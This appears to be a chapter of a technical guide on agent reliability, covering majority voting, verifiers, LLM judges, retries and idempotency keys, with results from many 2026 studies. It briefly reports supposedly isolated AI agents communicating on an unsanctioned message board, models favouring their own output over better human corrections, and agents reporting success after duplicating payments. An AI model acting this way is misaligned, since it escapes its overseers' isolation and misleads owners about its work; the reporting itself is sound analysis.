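A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to limit the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers, including voting. If all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no such method can be right on more than a share 1 − β. A vote will usually do worse, since it also fails when most, but not all, of the models are wrong.

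Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, so β was 5.2%. The best model failed on 16.4%, so a perfect method of picking the right answer from the 67 would have added only half a nine to its reliability. Because 17 is a small count, the true β could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In a smaller test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on the same five.

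Multiple-choice tests can hide the ceiling because models can guess the right option. When Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, but this would almost always happen even if all 52 guessed at random among four options. Chen then removed the options and had a panel of five models grade written answers. Of the 79 questions with complete results, ten defeated every model. A multiple-choice measurement is therefore not a reliable guide for an owner whose agent writes its own answers.

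Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine β, for the same reason that they don't determine the shared-failure floor. A standard statistical model that reproduced the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the observed share. The prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew. For a large vote, the owner therefore has to count the joint failures directly.

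### Programs written by language models

Language models make it easy to revive N-version programming. Ron and colleagues tried this only on the missile program. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on a fuller set of tests.

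A program counted as reliable only if it passed every test. On average, 88% of single programs did. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Using five programs instead of one thus cut failures from 12% to 9%, a gain of only about an eighth of a nine. The researchers calculated that five-version voting achieved 44% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

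The choice of models mattered far more than other ways of making programs differ. Mixing programming languages raised the share of the possible gain from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompt styles raised it from 42% to 44%. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in failures of any pair, and five-version votes drawn from these two models achieved 69% of the possible gain. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% reliability. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

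The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. Programs that failed on different tests often contained the same mistake. In one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, but most ignored the grid's layout and used only overall quantities such as its size. In another, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

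All these numbers depend on the choice of problems. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most programs solved and problems that most failed, because neither kind reveals much about shared faults. In everyday work, where many tasks are easy, failure rates would be lower, and the gain from a vote could be larger or smaller. But office jobs often lack the clear specifications of contest problems, and all the versions could misread an ambiguous instruction.

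### Which models to combine

If models failed independently, the best five to ask would be the five most accurate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this and show why it stops being true when errors are correlated. In their example from a medical exam, a group of models with an average accuracy of 81%, nearly all from the GPT family, voted for the wrong answer, while a mixed group with an average of 72% got it right. They instead add models one at a time, choosing the one whose answers add the most information to those already chosen. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, this beat choosing by accuracy alone.

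However, diversity alone is a poor guide, because two weaker models that agree can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the vote was 2 percentage points worse on average, and on a harder one it was 10 points worse.

The result changed when the models were about equally accurate. Chen compared a vote among three samples from the best model with a vote among single samples from three different models. The correlation between failures was 0.80 for samples from one model and 0.42 for different models. The mixed vote was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 of Chen's divisions of the samples. On competition mathematics, where the different models' failures had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was smaller and could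 have been due to chance.

All these correlations come from tests that are hard enough to separate good models from bad ones. MAKER's steps were easy, and the model could usually do them but sometimes made mistakes. That probably explains why voting worked so well there and so poorly on legal questions. An owner can't assume that a correlation from either setting applies to another job.

### A claim of 3.4 failures per million

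Patel and colleagues at the software company Lyzr claim that voting can bring office work up to manufacturing's Six Sigma standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a job into small actions, gets five answers to each from inexpensive models, groups the answers that mean about the same and accepts the largest group. When a vote is contested, it adds samples, up to 13. They assume that calls with different random seeds fail independently. By the majority formula, a 5% failure rate per call would then fall to 0.12% with five calls and about one in a million with 13. They report reaching 3.4 failures per million on financial documents, customer support and contracts.

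When the paper drops the assumption of independence, it uses the common-shock formula with correlation r. It reports failure correlations of 0.42 for samples of one model, 0.18 when the temperature varies and about 0.08 for models from different families. With the lowest of these correlations and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, which is 4,000 failures per million and more than a thousand times the reported rate.

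Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they can meet their target with a correlation r as high as about 0.99, but their derivation mistakenly solves for 1 − r instead of r. With 13 calls, the formula gives a maximum correlation of only about 0.00005.

Their own results also suggest that failures cluster. If each call failed independently 5% of the time, two or more of the first five would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions, but about 11% of votes were contested. Some actions may be much harder than others, or the system may be putting equivalent answers into different groups. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million would take at least a million actions with known right answers, and the description of the experiments doesn't give the number tested. The authors acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share.

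Runs meant to be separate can sometimes share information. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other on an unsanctioned message board. Copies of a model that can read each other's answers may repeat each other's mistakes, so shared files and networks belong on the owner's list of possible common causes of failure.

### When a vote adds a nine

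For the running example, adding one nine to a step means cutting its failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. A vote among samples of one model can do this only if the model's commonest answer is wrong on fewer than one step in 1,000. Call such a step a persistent error. The agent's owner can count persistent errors without running a large vote on everything:

1. Collect 10,000 steps from real jobs, with right answers that don't come from a vote, and run each step once. About 100 will fail.
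2. Run each failed step another 20 times. Count the steps on which some wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.
3. If there are clearly more than ten, more samples of this model will not add a nine. If there are fewer than five, a vote probably can.

The limit is five rather than ten because the first run misses some persistent errors. The model gets these steps wrong more than half the time, so a single run catches at least half of them on average. Testing for the full target of one failure in 10,000 takes more steps. With 100,000 steps, about 1,000 would fail, and repeating those would bring the total to 120,000 calls. Finding fewer than five persistent errors would suggest that the model meets the target.

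The owner then has to choose a voting rule and test it, because a small vote will still sometimes fail on steps where the right answer is only slightly more likely than a wrong one. The rule needs answers that a program can match, such as a number, a choice from a list or an exact command. Grouping longer answers by meaning is riskier, because software that measures similarity can rate two sentences as almost identical when they differ by one digit. Where possible, the owner should have each call return the part that matters in a fixed format, and take the vote on that part before the agent acts.

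The persistent errors are also the right cases for testing other remedies. The owner can run a second model on them, and on a sample of the remaining steps to see what it gets wrong that the first model got right. If the second model is better overall, switching to it may cost less than any vote. If the two are about equally good and miss different steps, a mixed vote is worth trying. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each sample so that the same phrase doesn't cause an error every time. Varying the prompt did little for the programs of Nogueira and colleagues, but twenty reworded runs of each persistent error will show whether the right answer becomes the most common one.

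## Using a verifier to catch errors

Voting fails on steps where the model's most common answer is wrong. A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects a single output. It can still help on these steps because it compares the output with the task instead of with other outputs. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it adds up an invoice, a vote returns the wrong total, but a program that adds the line items again will reject it.

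A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between the two. In the running example, 99% of steps are correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would judge 99% of steps correctly but catch no errors.

### One check and one retry

Suppose a step fails with probability e and the verifier catches a share q of the wrong outputs. After a rejection the agent tries once more, and the retry fails with probability e′. If the verifier never rejects a right output, the step can end wrong in only two ways. Either the verifier misses the error, which has probability e(1 − q), or it catches the error and the retry is wrong too, which has probability e × q × e′. Together,

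P(step fails) = e(1 − q) + e q e′.

In the running example, e is 1%, and so is e′ if the retry is as good as the first try. With a verifier that catches 90% of errors, the step fails about 0.11% of the time, the same as with a backup of equal coverage, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Missed errors cause nearly all of the remaining failures, so a better retry would hardly help. For the job to succeed 99% of the time with a single unchecked retry per step, the verifier would have to catch 99.995% of errors.

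A verifier may also miss an error for the same reason that the agent made it. If both use the same outdated price list, the verifier will accept the agent's wrong price. Anchan and Sen allow for this by multiplying q by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability that the cause of an error also makes the verifier miss it. If ρ is 30%, a verifier that would otherwise catch 90% of errors catches only 63%.

False rejections do less damage here. If the verifier rejects 5% of correct outputs, the job needs about six retries instead of one, and five of those rejections are mistaken. Each needless retry has a 1% chance of replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

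| Verifier | Failure per step | Success of the 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 36.6% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.11% | 90% |
| Catches 90%, rejects 5% of right outputs | 0.16% | 85% |
| Catches 90%, but 30% of errors also blind it | 0.38% | 69% |
| Perfect | 0.01% | 99% |

Checks cost money, and they help most on the steps that fail most, because one check and retry lowers a step's failure probability by q e(1 − e′). Suppose 90 of the 100 steps never fail and the other ten fail 10% of the time. Checking only those ten raises job success from 35% to 83%, and checking the other 90 would add nothing. Anchan and Sen also count the verifier's tokens against the same budget as the agent's thinking, so a check is worth having only if it prevents more failures than the agent would have avoided by thinking longer.

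### Sampling until something passes

Even with a good verifier, sampling a weak model until an output passes can let through many errors. Suppose 10% of the model's outputs are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts all 100 right outputs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 69% of the accepted outputs (100 of 145) are right.

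Drawing more samples doesn't change this figure. The owner keeps the first output that passes, and it has a 69% chance of being right whether it was the second sample or the two-hundredth. In general, if a share s of samples is right, the verifier accepts a share a of wrong outputs and rejects a share b of right ones, then

P(right, given accepted) = s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a].

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − b)/a. In the example the factor is 20, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 20 to 9. Odds of 99 to 1 would take a factor of 891, so the verifier could accept only about one wrong output in 900. The table shows the ceiling for verifiers that never reject a right output:

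| Share of samples that are right | Accepts 5% of wrong outputs | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

The bottom row applies to the running example. If the verifier checks every retry as well as the first try, and retries fail independently, catching 99% of errors is enough for a 99% chance of finishing the job.

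In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled programs from models of varying ability, with at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The verifier was the unit tests that came with each set, which run a program on a few inputs and check the results. Much larger sets of hidden tests then showed which of the accepted programs were actually correct.

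The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Several models' accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of samples would have let those models catch up. The formula predicts such a gap even if wrong programs from weak and strong models are equally likely to pass, because a weak model submits more wrong programs for each right one. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. One task was to find the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

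More sampling can even do harm when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs. With a limit of two attempts, the owner gets a right answer on 50% of tasks, a wrong one on 5% and no answer on the others. With no limit, 58% of the answers are right and 42% are wrong. By the third attempt, nearly all the unsolved tasks are hard ones, where an accepted output is right only 17% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the owner should stop after two attempts.

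Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. For some model families, however, wrong acceptances rose only slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when errors did little harm.

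### Proof checkers

To choose a verifier, the owner should look at how much it has in common with the model whose work it checks. From most to least separate, the main kinds are:

1. Proof checkers and exact tests, which apply fixed rules to the output.
2. Execution in the world, such as running a program or looking up whether a booking exists.
3. A different model.
4. The same model.

Stroebl and colleagues class a proof checker as an oracle, a verifier that never accepts a wrong output. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules. Such a verifier sets no limit below 100% on the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, and a thousand failed attempts only take time.

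In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time depends on n roughly as

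2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. Many other results about hard problems had assumed the hypothesis, so an undetected error would have misled a whole field.

A model can take part in this kind of check without weakening it much. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the proofs also translated them into Lean. If it had also judged them, it could have repeated its own mistakes. Instead, Lean's kernel checks the proofs and rejects any invalid step, even one the model had marked as correct.

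The kernel doesn't check whether the model proved the right statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Lean statement is correct, and its time bound, though slightly weaker than the paper's, still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the theorem, though true, won't help anyone solve a real scheduling problem faster.

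Other formal statements match their papers less closely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released that month. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems were released with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and the 38 theorems may well be true. But a reader who assumed that any theorem released with Lean code had been verified would have accepted about one in eight without any check of its main claim.

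Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the model may have changed the argument while translating it. They give OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as an example of this. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This limits automatic translation in general, but an expert can still compare one short statement with its Lean version, as Szeider did. Once the statement is right, the Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it has to check that argument too.

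The checker can also have faults. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. The post recommends further tests on AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically.

The agent's owner will run into a verifier that checks the wrong property more often than one with a bug in its kernel. For example, a program can check perfectly that a ledger balances and still accept a payment to the wrong supplier.

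### Tests that reject right answers

Running a program shows what it does, but only on the inputs tested. Tests can be too lenient, as HumanEval's were, or too strict, for instance if they require a particular function name or error message that the task description didn't specify.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, had lost its value as a benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

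Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections the lesser problem, since the owner can keep sampling until a right answer passes. Resampling works if the verifier rejects right answers at random. But if a test rejects every right answer to a task, more samples won't help, and any answer that passes is wrong. Even random rejections lower the share of accepted outputs that are right. In the example where that share is 69%, a verifier that also rejected half of the right outputs would lower it to 53%.

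### Models as judges

Many outputs, such as summaries and plans, have no exact test, so owners often ask a model to judge them. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a study of how often such judges accept incorrect work and reject correct work. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and all fourteen then judged the feedback. Most accepted nearly all the correct feedback but also much of the incorrect feedback. A model's leaderboard rating did not predict how well it caught errors.

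When judges are this lenient, a majority vote among them catches fewer errors than a single judge. Suppose each of five judges rejects 30% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones, independently of the others. A majority rejects only 16% of wrong outputs, because each judge accepts most of them. If a single rejection blocks an output, the panel catches 83% of the wrong ones but also rejects about 10% of the right ones. AICET's researchers propose a similar rule, a minority veto. The gain would be smaller if the judges missed the same errors.

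A model is probably least reliable as a verifier when it judges its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own research and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If such a model chooses between its draft and a person's correction, it may reject the correction.

Starting the check in a new conversation may help. Anchan and Sen suggest that a model is less likely to repeat its error if it checks the output without the record that led to it. They call this an untested hypothesis and describe a test that runs the same verifier prompt on the same outputs with and without that record.

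### Nine judges, about two votes

Judges from different companies also tend to err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

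The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine such judges count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. This estimate already allowed for some pairs being harder than others, which explained only 7% of the shortfall.

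All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63% of the other pairs. An owner could use disagreement to decide which outputs a person should read, but shouldn't treat agreement as proof that an output is correct.

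Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the majority's answer to those isn't always the only reasonable one. This is less of a concern on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. There the nine judges counted as 1.99 votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

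Kohli tried several remedies on the sentence pairs. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the labels and raising the temperature had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different families hardly helped either, because in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

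### Combining judges that err together

If the judges' errors overlap, the owner can at least avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose judges A and B are each right 80% of the time, judge C is right 90% of the time, and half of the outputs are right. A and B accept an output and C rejects it. If all three err independently, the odds that the output is right are 4 × 4 to 9, a probability of 64%, and the owner should accept it. But if B always copies A, their two votes should count as one, so the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the owner should reject it.

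*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) develops this idea for judges that overlap only partly. The method gives a weight to each vote and, in its fullest version, to each pair of votes. The pair weights matter when judges agree more often on one kind of output than on the other, for example if they share a weakness for fluent but wrong answers. The paper proves that methods which assume independence can keep making avoidable errors no matter how many judges the owner adds. The new method did better than the older ones on three real datasets.

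An earlier workshop paper, *From Many Voices to One*, also models features that sway several judges at once, such as the length of an answer. Kohli reports that this approach cut errors by up to 25% in that paper's tests. In Kohli's own experiments, standard ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weighting them by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

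A single faulty judge can also shift a panel's average score by any amount, as *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, ICML 2026) proves. The paper proposes a more robust way to combine the scores. Taking the middle score is a simple protection against one faulty judge, as it is against one faulty temperature sensor.

Even with these results, keeping only the best judge isn't always the right choice. Identifying the best judge requires outputs with known right answers, and the best judge can change from task to task. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don’t Curate*, found that with such a labelled set, keeping the weaker judges can give better estimates of the probability that an output is right. An owner who sends doubtful outputs to a person needs those estimates.

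### Measuring a verifier

The owner can estimate both error rates by running the verifier on outputs already judged by other means. In the running example, 10,000 steps contain about 100 errors. If the verifier catches 90 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. To show that the verifier catches at least 99% of errors, the owner would need to test it on about 300 errors without a miss, which requires about 30,000 steps. The false rejection rate is much easier to measure because correct outputs are plentiful.

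Planting errors takes less work, but it can make a verifier look better than it is. When the agent misreads a document, its error may share a cause with the verifier's own mistakes, while a digit that the owner changes at random does not. A verifier could catch 90% of the planted errors but only 63% of the agent's own, and the job would succeed 69% of the time instead of the expected 90%. Planted errors are therefore useful for finding out quickly that a verifier is bad, but the owner needs the agent's own errors to decide whether it is good enough.

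## When trying again helps

A retry is a form of redundancy in which the second attempt runs after the first has failed. It is possible only if the failure is detected, for example by a verifier or through an error message, and it works only if the cause of the failure has gone away. An average failure rate doesn't show how often the cause goes away before the retry.

Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks on average and gets up to three tries at each, with a perfect check after every try. If each try independently has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail with probability 0.1³, so 0.1% of tasks remain unsolved. If one task in ten always fails and the rest never do, 10% remain unsolved.

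Most real work probably lies somewhere between these cases. One way to describe it is to let each task's failure probability θ follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, a spread of probabilities that also averages 10%. About 62% of tasks then fail less than 1% of the time, while 8% fail more than half the time. The share that remains after three tries is the average of θ³:

E[θ³] = (0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.0385, or about 3.9%.

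| Tries | Random failures | One task in ten always fails | Difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 2.4% |

When tasks vary in difficulty, reducing the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 180 tries instead of three. The tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones, so after k failures the next try succeeds with probability 0.9/(k + 1), which is 45% after one failure, 30% after two and 22.5% after three.

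### Bugs that vanish and bugs that stay

Gray (1985) argued in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* that most faults left in mature software vanish on retry. Gray worked at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. He reasoned that reviews, testing and months of use remove the faults that recur every time, because programmers can easily reproduce them. The remaining faults depend on rare coincidences, such as two processes accessing the same data at the wrong moment. If the program resets and tries again, conditions are slightly different and it usually succeeds. Gray called these faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to disappear when someone looks for them, and called the repeatable kind Bohrbugs.

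To test whether retrying gets past software faults, Gray read the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues output for printers, on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The retry failed for only one of 132 software faults, so it added about two nines. Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of cases, which adds only 0.6 of a nine.

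The delay between the tries is essential, since two processors running in lockstep, as Gray noted, hit the same software bug together.

In 2000, two researchers at the University of Michigan tested Gray's argument on three open-source programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They classified 139 serious faults that users had reported in released versions. Of these, 113 would recur whenever the program received the same requests. One version of Apache, for example, crashed on any very long web address. Another 14 faults depended on a condition that would probably persist, such as a full disk. Only 12, or 9%, had a temporary cause that a simple retry would avoid.

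Gray counted failures in operation, so a fault that caused a hundred failures counted a hundred times. The Michigan researchers counted each fault once, and they acknowledged that users may not report crashes they can't reproduce. Tandem probably also tested its software more thoroughly, while the open-source programs were gaining new features quickly.

They also meant different things by a retry. The Michigan researchers assumed that the program keeps all its data and repeats exactly the same requests, but Tandem's backup processes often differed from the ones that had failed. Lee and Iyer found in 1993 that these backups recovered from 82% of software faults in Tandem's operating system. When the Michigan researchers left out cases where the backup had started from a different state, had never repeated the task or had been the only process affected, 29% of the faults were transient. A program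 can therefore recover from more faults if the retry changes something.

### Solved once and solved every time

Two measures help to show which kind of failure an agent has. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent try, then

P(at least one of k tries succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all k tries succeed) = p^k.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it solves the task every time, both averaged over many tasks. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any try, then in 20 tries it will solve nearly all the tasks at least once and almost none of them every time. If it instead always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, both measures are 60%. A wider gap between the two measures therefore suggests that more of the failures are random rather than systematic.

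An evaluator who runs a task n times and gets s successes can estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(s, k)/C(n, k).

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every task 20 times, starting from the same records each time. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all failed runs that fell on tasks the model never solved:

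| Model | One try | At least once in 20 | All 20 times | Failures on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed almost equally often on one try, but their failures need different fixes. Most of Astra's failures are on tasks it never solved in 20 tries, so they call for a different method or model. Most of Kimi's are on tasks it sometimes solved, so retries could fix many of them. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all 20 tries about a third of the time, so some of the never-solved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible.

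In the same study, 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed at least one record. Retrying only when an agent crashed or gave up would have missed these failures.

Other tests show both intermittent and recurring failures. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times as high when one success in three tries was enough as when all three tries had to succeed, and many models failed all three tries on about half the tasks. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got all three tries right, and the failures tended to recur.

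For the best models on easier tasks, most failures can come from a few tasks that they fail repeatedly. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on the Ruby on Rails website that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs on 21 web-programming tasks. The model had three runs at each task and solved 20 tasks at least once, so the one it never solved accounts for three of the five failures.

### When the agent repeats its mistake

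When an agent tries again, it usually continues from a record of its failed attempt. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that this record makes the next try less likely to succeed. The main evidence comes from Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first try and 81.2% within three tries. If the tries had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model accounts for the difference by lowering the success rate of later tries to 11%.

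The model fits closely, but Yang chose the 11% to match this one result. Differences in difficulty between problems could also explain the shortfall. Two other coding agents, which started afresh on each try, solved 49.5% and 44.1% of problems within five tries. If the tries had been independent, they would have solved 86.7% and 79.0%. Yang attributes those gaps to some problems being harder than others.

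*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how the record of a failed call affects the next choice of six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible actions, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after they had seen it fail. Most of the rise came from having the text of the failed call in the context, regardless of the error message's content. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help.

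Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition even more common. These models always output the most probable next word, so the same context produced the same call again. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the one before it by something other than the failed call itself.

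Larger models can have the opposite problem. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error called for repeating the same request, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so at most 37% of the time. Removing the failed exchange also caused a problem, because Llama models then often failed to stop when they should have. The researchers avoided this by keeping the exchange and adding a message with a description of the error and instructions for what to do next. This raised success after explicit errors by 10 to 14 percentage points on one benchmark but made no measurable difference on another. An owner therefore has to test how much of the failed attempt to keep.

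Starting again also uses up part of the budget. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) points out that a restart helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the current one. Suppose half of an agent's runs are going to fail, and an alarm flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. If the owner restarts after every alarm and a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, overall success rises from 50% to 85%. If the remaining budget is too small for any fresh attempt to succeed, overall success falls to 45%.

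In tests on 19 programming problems, restarting after 16 model calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but all of the gain came from a single failed attempt. For a second model, restarting at the same point lowered the success rate by 42 percentage points. Clearing the conversation while keeping the edited files didn't raise success either.

If a retry in a fresh context also fails, the owner can change the method or the model. For example, an agent that has twice misread a scanned invoice could request the original file or pass the job to a model that reads images better.

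### When an action happens twice

When a payment request times out, an agent can't tell whether the request never arrived, the payment went through and only the reply was lost, or the request is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on such failures in simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work.

Before retrying, the six strongest models usually checked what had happened. When only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, the action was duplicated in 74% of cases. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

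Li proves that checking can't solve the problem without a limit on how late a request may arrive. Suppose an agent always completes a payment within ten minutes if the first request was lost. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request was only slow and arrives after twenty minutes, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one before then, so it sends the second request anyway and pays twice.

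The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out each key's request at most once and answers repeats with the original result. When every action that needed a key accepted one, agents used them in 98% of cases, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry. Waiting was less reliable and much slower when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. With waits of up to an hour before checking, agents completed the task exactly once in 84% of cases, and runs averaged 50 minutes. With keys, they did so in 92% of cases, and runs took about one minute.

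Software can build the key automatically. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to an interval. The rounding is risky because a retry in the next interval gets a new key, and two intended payments of the same amount in one interval may share one. It is safer to create one key for each intended action and store it until the action is complete.

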